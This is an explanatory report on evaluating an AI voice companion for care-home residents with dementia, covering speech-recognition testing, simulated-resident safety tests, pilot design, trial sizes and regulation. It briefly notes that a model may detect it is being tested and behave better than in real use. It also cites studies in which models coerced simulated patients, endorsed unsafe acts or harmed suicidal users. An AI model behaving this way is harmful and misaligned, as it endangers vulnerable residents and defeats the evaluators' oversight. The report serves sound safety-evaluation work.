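### Testing what the companion hears

A voice companion can respond only to what its software hears. Engineers measure speech recognition by the word error rate:

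WER = (S + D + I) / N

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* (2026), a review, describes a test of OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition software on voice commands from 83 older adults. The error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, deletes or inserts divided by the number of words the person said, averaged 0.21 for speakers with dementia and about 0.08 for those without cognitive impairment. If errors fell on words at random, Whisper would get a whole ten-word sentence right about 9% of the time for speakers with dementia and 43% of the time for unimpaired speakers. Speakers with mild cognitive impairment did not differ significantly from unimpaired speakers, so a test on them would not reveal the higher error rate for people with dementia.

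Chan and colleagues also name speech recognition as the technical barrier that studies of conversational AI in dementia report most consistently. The company should therefore test its software on recordings of people with dementia, including people with quiet voices and regional accents. It should also check whether the companion guesses or asks the person to repeat themselves when it is unsure what they said. Being asked to repeat a question is tiresome, but guessing could be dangerous if the question was about medication.

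### Testing what it says to simulated residents

Researchers often test a system's replies by having one language model play the user and another score the transcript. They can run thousands of conversations this way without putting anyone at risk.

*DemMA* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that simulates dementia patients. Each patient has a background that includes one of nine types or stages of dementia, a personality that fits the type, and a memory profile that determines what the patient can still recall. The model generates the patient's words and adds labels for behaviour, such as fidgeting, sighing or pushing the carer away.

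In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) then had language models act as this patient's carer. Each of the 200 test scenarios combined a care task, such as a meal or medicine, with a factual conflict, such as confusion about the time or about whether the patient had taken a tablet. A judge model flagged any dialogue in which the carer endorsed, did or permitted something unsafe, or coerced a patient who was becoming more upset. It flagged 8.9% of dialogues with GPT-5.4 and 9.4% with Gemini 3.1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 for politeness but only 0.40 for maintaining the patient's welfare, so a test of politeness alone would have missed the welfare problem.

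The researchers also trained a small model with the simulated patient, which cut the model's rate of flagged dialogues from 22.4% to 2.1%. But they used the same simulated patient for training and testing, so the model may have learned to handle that patient rather than people with dementia.

In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models respond to risks to older users in general. They sent the models 500 prompts in which an older person might come to harm, for example by repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark. A reply passed only if it named the age-related risk and did not help with the dangerous plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 89.8% of the time, GPT-5.1 56.2% and GPT-4.1 mini 22.6%.

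A failing score does not necessarily mean that a reply was bad. About two-thirds of GPT-5.1's failures met one of the two criteria. A reply that sensibly suggested waiting for help would still fail if it did not mention the user's age-related risk, though a capable 70-year-old might prefer it. The more useful finding is that most models labelled at least 60% of the prompts unsafe when asked to classify them, yet often answered the same prompts unsafely. Evaluators therefore have to observe how a companion responds to a danger, not just ask whether it recognises one.

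Fan and colleagues tested single messages. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to hold 960 conversations of 20 turns each with chatbots through their public interfaces. The simulated users expressed suicidal thoughts or described a suicide plan. A judge model found an average of 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. One of the six simulated users was an older person, but none of the profiles included dementia.

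Other tests of companion apps also do not cover dementia. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports that 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful in 1,674 dialogues with simulated users, some of whom had eating disorders or post-traumatic stress. *CompanionSafe* (2026) covers self-harm, manipulation and other harms in relationships with AI companions, again using invented users and model-written dialogues.

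The company would need to add tests for its own residents. A simulated resident could ask when her dead husband is coming home, accuse her daughter of theft, say she is leaving the building at night, or ask whether the companion is a real person. She should also ask the same question ten times, as a forgetful person might, and evaluators should score every answer. The dialogues behind Song and colleagues' simulated patient have at most eight turns, which is too few for ten repetitions.

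### Where simulated residents mislead

Language models tend to be too articulate to imitate dementia well. Song and colleagues found that ordinary models playing a patient drift back towards the fluent, polite style of an assistant. Experts rated the realism of these simulated patients at 1.8 out of 5 on average, and adding a clinical profile raised this only to 2.2. Song and colleagues designed their own simulated patient to correct this, but built it without real patients' conversations.

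Simulated users can be unrealistic even when they stand in for people without dementia. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often gave more favourable ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that tests with simulated users underestimated an AI system's success with people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so researchers cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

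In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults imaginary medical scenarios. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than people who used their usual sources. Many left out important symptoms, and someone with dementia might leave out even more. When the researchers replaced the people with simulated patients, the results improved and only weakly matched those of the human participants.

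Expert approval does not solve this problem. In *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated psychiatric patients and rated their authenticity at 4.6 out of 5. Li and colleagues warn that this rating does not show that the simulation works as real patients' minds do, and that any safety result from the simulation depends on its validity.

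A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a resident. Developers have reported signs that some models can detect this. An implausibly fluent simulated patient would make a test easier to detect. Evaluators could include passages from real conversations, with permission, and later check whether the companion behaves the same way in ordinary use.

A dangerous reply to a simulated resident is a good reason to delay a pilot. A test that finds no dangerous replies is much weaker evidence, and should lead only to a closely supervised pilot.

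### A supervised pilot

The pilot might involve 20 residents for four weeks, with a carer in the room whenever the companion is on. It would be used to find practical problems and learn whether a larger trial is feasible. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which 30 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment had either a home voice assistant or enhanced usual care for 12 weeks. Each person who had the assistant chose two or three goals with a psychologist and a care partner.

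Residents who can consent should decide for themselves, and researchers should follow the local rules on proxy consent for the others. Researchers should ask for separate consent to talking with the companion and to keeping recordings, and should reassess capacity every month. Staff should also ask for the resident's agreement at every session, as Moyle and colleagues did with PARO. The companion should not start a conversation during the pilot. If a resident does not answer when a carer offers the companion, the carer should leave it off.

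Before the first session, the researchers should ask a carer how each resident shows refusal, and write down what will end a session, a resident's participation or the whole study. For example:

| What happens | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| The resident turns away, covers her ears or tells the companion to be quiet | End the session and offer it again another day |
| She refuses on three separate days | End her participation unless she asks for the companion |
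| She remains distressed for half an hour afterwards, or misses meals, sleep or visits because of the companion | Pause her use until a clinician outside the research team has reviewed it |
| The companion says it is human, or encourages someone to leave the building, change their medicine or send money | Switch it off in every home until the company has fixed the fault and repeated the earlier tests |

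Other teams might choose different limits, but they should set them before the pilot so that enthusiasm for the product cannot influence the decision. An independent committee should be able to stop the study without the company's agreement.

A pilot cannot show that serious harm is rare. If nobody among n residents is harmed, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

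1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 residents this is 14%. For 340 residents, it is 0.9%.

### Arms and sample size for the randomized trial

The main trial would assign whole care homes to one of three groups. The first would get the companion. The second would get the same device playing recorded music, stories and messages from relatives, with the same introduction from staff and for the same length of time. The third would continue with usual care. Comparing the companion with the recordings would show what conversation adds, much as comparing PARO, the robotic seal, with a switched-off version showed what its robotics added. Comparing the recordings with usual care would show the combined effect of the device, the sound and the visit from staff.

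The number of residents depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. In reviews of robots for dementia, the average effect on agitation is roughly g = 0.3, so a trial would need 15.7 / 0.09, or about 174 residents per arm.

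Because the trial assigns whole homes to each arm, researchers have to multiply this number by 1.95. This assumes 15 residents per home and the intracluster correlation of 0.068 that Moyle and colleagues found for staff-rated agitation. Each arm then needs about 340 residents, or 23 homes, so a three-arm trial needs 69 homes and more than 1,000 residents.

These figures do not allow for dropout. About 7% of the Australian residents had died or left by week 15, and if 10% did so in this trial, researchers would need to recruit about 380 per arm. Moyle and colleagues had about 138 per arm. By the same formula, the smallest effect a trial of that size can reliably detect on staff ratings is about 0.47, which is larger than the average effect in any of the reviews.

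Researchers could reduce these numbers by recruiting eight residents per home instead of 15, which would cut the requirement to about 257 residents per arm but require 33 homes per arm. Including more homes would also show how much the effect varies between homes, which Kim and Jeon recommend that future trials account for when setting their sample size. Adjusting for residents' starting scores could reduce the numbers by up to about half if those scores correlate with later ones at 0.7.

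The effect size of 0.3 comes mostly from comparisons of robots with usual care. The companion's advantage over recorded audio could easily be half as large. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so detecting an effect of 0.15 would take about 1,360 residents per arm, and few companies or public funders would pay for a trial that large.

A separate crossover study could answer that question. Each resident would use the companion for some weeks and the recordings for others, in random order. If scores in the two periods correlate at 0.5, a study of about 350 residents could detect a difference of 0.15. This design is suitable for measuring comfort that fades quickly, but not dependence or a loss of visitors, which could persist into the next period.

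### Keeping the outcomes apart

Chan and colleagues rated at least one outcome at high risk of bias in five of the eight randomized trials they reviewed, mainly because of selective reporting or how researchers measured outcomes. Researchers should therefore publicly name one main outcome before the trial begins, which for this companion could be agitation over the whole day. They should report the following five kinds of result separately, because a good result on one can hide a bad result on another.

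| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Engagement | Record when the resident uses the companion, for how long, and who starts the conversation |
| Comfort | Observe agitation and mood during sessions and at other times of day |
| Transfer to people | Observe how much the resident talks with staff, relatives and other residents when the device is off |
| Displaced contact | Count visits, calls and minutes with staff, and compare them with those in the other two groups |
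| Harm | Record distress, lost sleep, missed meals, falls, frightening false beliefs and dangerous replies |

Comfort alone may justify using an AI companion, provided that residents do not lose human contact. But if the company advertises it as a way to keep people sociable, the evidence for that claim should come from observing residents when it is off.

The people who score these outcomes should not know which group a home is in. Staff will know, so the trial needs outside observers who visit when the devices are out of sight. Each observer should cover homes in all three groups, so that a strict observer does not make one group look worse. At the end, researchers should ask the observers to guess each home's group. If they guess much better than chance, the concealment has failed.

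Sessions are harder to disguise from observers. Researchers could show them silent video to hide whether the speaker was talking or playing a recording, but a resident who was clearly chatting would reveal which it was. A researcher could also sit down with a carer to complete the staff questionnaire, because many of the Australian staff left theirs unfinished.

### Taking the companion away

After 12 weeks, researchers could randomly choose half of the homes using the companion to stop for six weeks while the others continue. Families and staff should know about this from the start, and staff should plan another activity for the times when residents used to talk to the companion.

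In a review, Chan and colleagues describe a trial of the humanoid robot Kabochan with 103 nursing-home residents. By week 16, residents' symptoms were causing their carers significantly less distress. The trial also included a phase in which researchers took the robot away, and symptoms had returned by week 24. The reviewers think this pattern is a sign that the robot contributed to the improvement. The pattern also suggests that the benefit depended on keeping the robot.

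If residents who lose the companion return to the same level of agitation as residents in the usual-care homes, the benefit was temporary. If they become more agitated than those residents, losing the companion may have harmed them. Moyle and colleagues found a possible sign of such harm five weeks after their sessions ended, when residents who had used the switched-off seal showed less pleasure than those in usual care. This difference could be due to chance, since it was one of many comparisons.

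With about 170 residents in each half, the withdrawal phase could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 or more. Researchers should therefore also look at individual residents who become distressed, and return the companion to anyone whose distress does not pass.

### Release, updates and closure

If the results are good, the company could reduce supervision in steps. At first a carer would stay in the room. Later a nurse would instead review every conversation the next day. Eventually the nurse would review only the conversations that software had flagged and a random sample of the rest. This would also give residents more privacy.

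Supervision of a voice companion could follow a similar path. At first a carer would stay in the room. Later a nurse would review every conversation the next day, and eventually only those that software had flagged and a random sample of the rest. This would also intrude less on residents' privacy.

After release, the company should record which version of the companion was used in each conversation and give staff and families a simple way to report problems. Care homes should keep tracking residents' visits and time with staff.

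Evaluators should repeat the earlier tests after any change to the model, its instructions, its memory or its voice. Lalwani and Salam made several models less safe merely by telling them to validate users more strongly. Liao and colleagues point out that companies update companion apps without public version numbers, so homes may not know that anything has changed. A contract could require notice of each update and let the home delay it.

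The contract should also cover the end of the service. The company could promise six months' notice, set aside enough money to honour that promise, and delete residents' recordings afterwards. The device should still play recorded audio without the company's servers, and the trial would already have shown how residents respond to recordings. Staff could shorten the conversations gradually so that the voice doesn't disappear overnight, as it did for some children with Moxie.

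### What regulators require

Current law does not require most of this evaluation.

| Rules | Do they cover adults with dementia? | Do they require a trial? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Yes, through age and disability | No |
| US medical-device rules | Yes, if the company intends a medical use | Sometimes |
| US state chatbot laws | Usually only as ordinary users | Generally not |

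Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers effects the company did not intend, so it could apply to an AI companion that persuades a confused resident to send money. But it does not require the company to look for such effects before release, and without monitoring they may go unnoticed.

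In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or mitigate a disease. An AI companion sold to reduce agitation in dementia would probably qualify, while the same product sold to keep older people company might not. Even for a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration often doesn't require a new trial if the maker shows that the device is similar to one already on the market.

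State chatbot laws focus on children. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislative commission JCOTS, says that 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026 and that ten of the laws had specific provisions for minors. *AI Chatbots Used as Therapists, Companions*, an article on the legal news site Legal Examiner, says that almost none of the new laws address older users, cognitive decline or dependency. The claim about dependency may be too broad, because JCOTS lists it among the risks that recent laws try to reduce.

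Adults with dementia benefit from rules that protect every user. California's SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. Tennessee prohibits companies from marketing AI as a qualified mental health professional and, according to Legal Examiner, lets people sue if such a product misleads and harms them. Neither rule requires companies to find out how their companion chatbots affect people who can't remember earlier conversations.

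JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting, and recommends laws that require more transparency. It also recommends regulating design features rather than content. Limiting features that prolong conversations, for example, could protect people with dementia without requiring them to prove a diagnosis.

### Are trials too slow?

Companies can change these products every month, while a trial in 69 homes would probably take about two years from planning to publication. Bean and colleagues' study, for example, appeared in February 2026 but tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which newer models had already overtaken. A company could fairly object that such results apply to a product few people still use. Residents also lose out during the delay if the companion would have comforted them.

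Some of what the trial measures changes more slowly than the software. An update may improve the companion's conversation, but it will not increase the home's staffing or reverse a resident's memory loss. Whether relatives visit less when a machine provides company depends largely on the relatives. A home could therefore still use the results for an old version to decide what to watch for in a new one.

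The trial can also accommodate product updates. The company could keep one version in use for the 18 weeks of the main trial and withdrawal phase, except for urgent safety fixes. When a better version is ready, researchers could add it as a new arm and compare it with the same usual-care homes, instead of recruiting new ones for every release. Once the companion is on sale, the company could send each major update to a random half of homes first and compare residents' distress, sleep and human contact over the next month. Software companies already test new features this way, usually to see whether people use them more.

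Under US medical device law, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan that describes which changes a manufacturer will make and how it will test them, so each change does not need a new review. A similar plan for an AI companion could allow small changes after simulated tests and require a new pilot for a different model or a new kind of memory.

Slow harms take time to discover, however quickly the software improves. Researchers need six months to learn whether residents have fewer visitors after six months. If a new version differs so much that earlier results no longer apply, the company does not know that version's long-term effects. The company could still offer it to residents, but with a carer nearby and someone reviewing the conversations.
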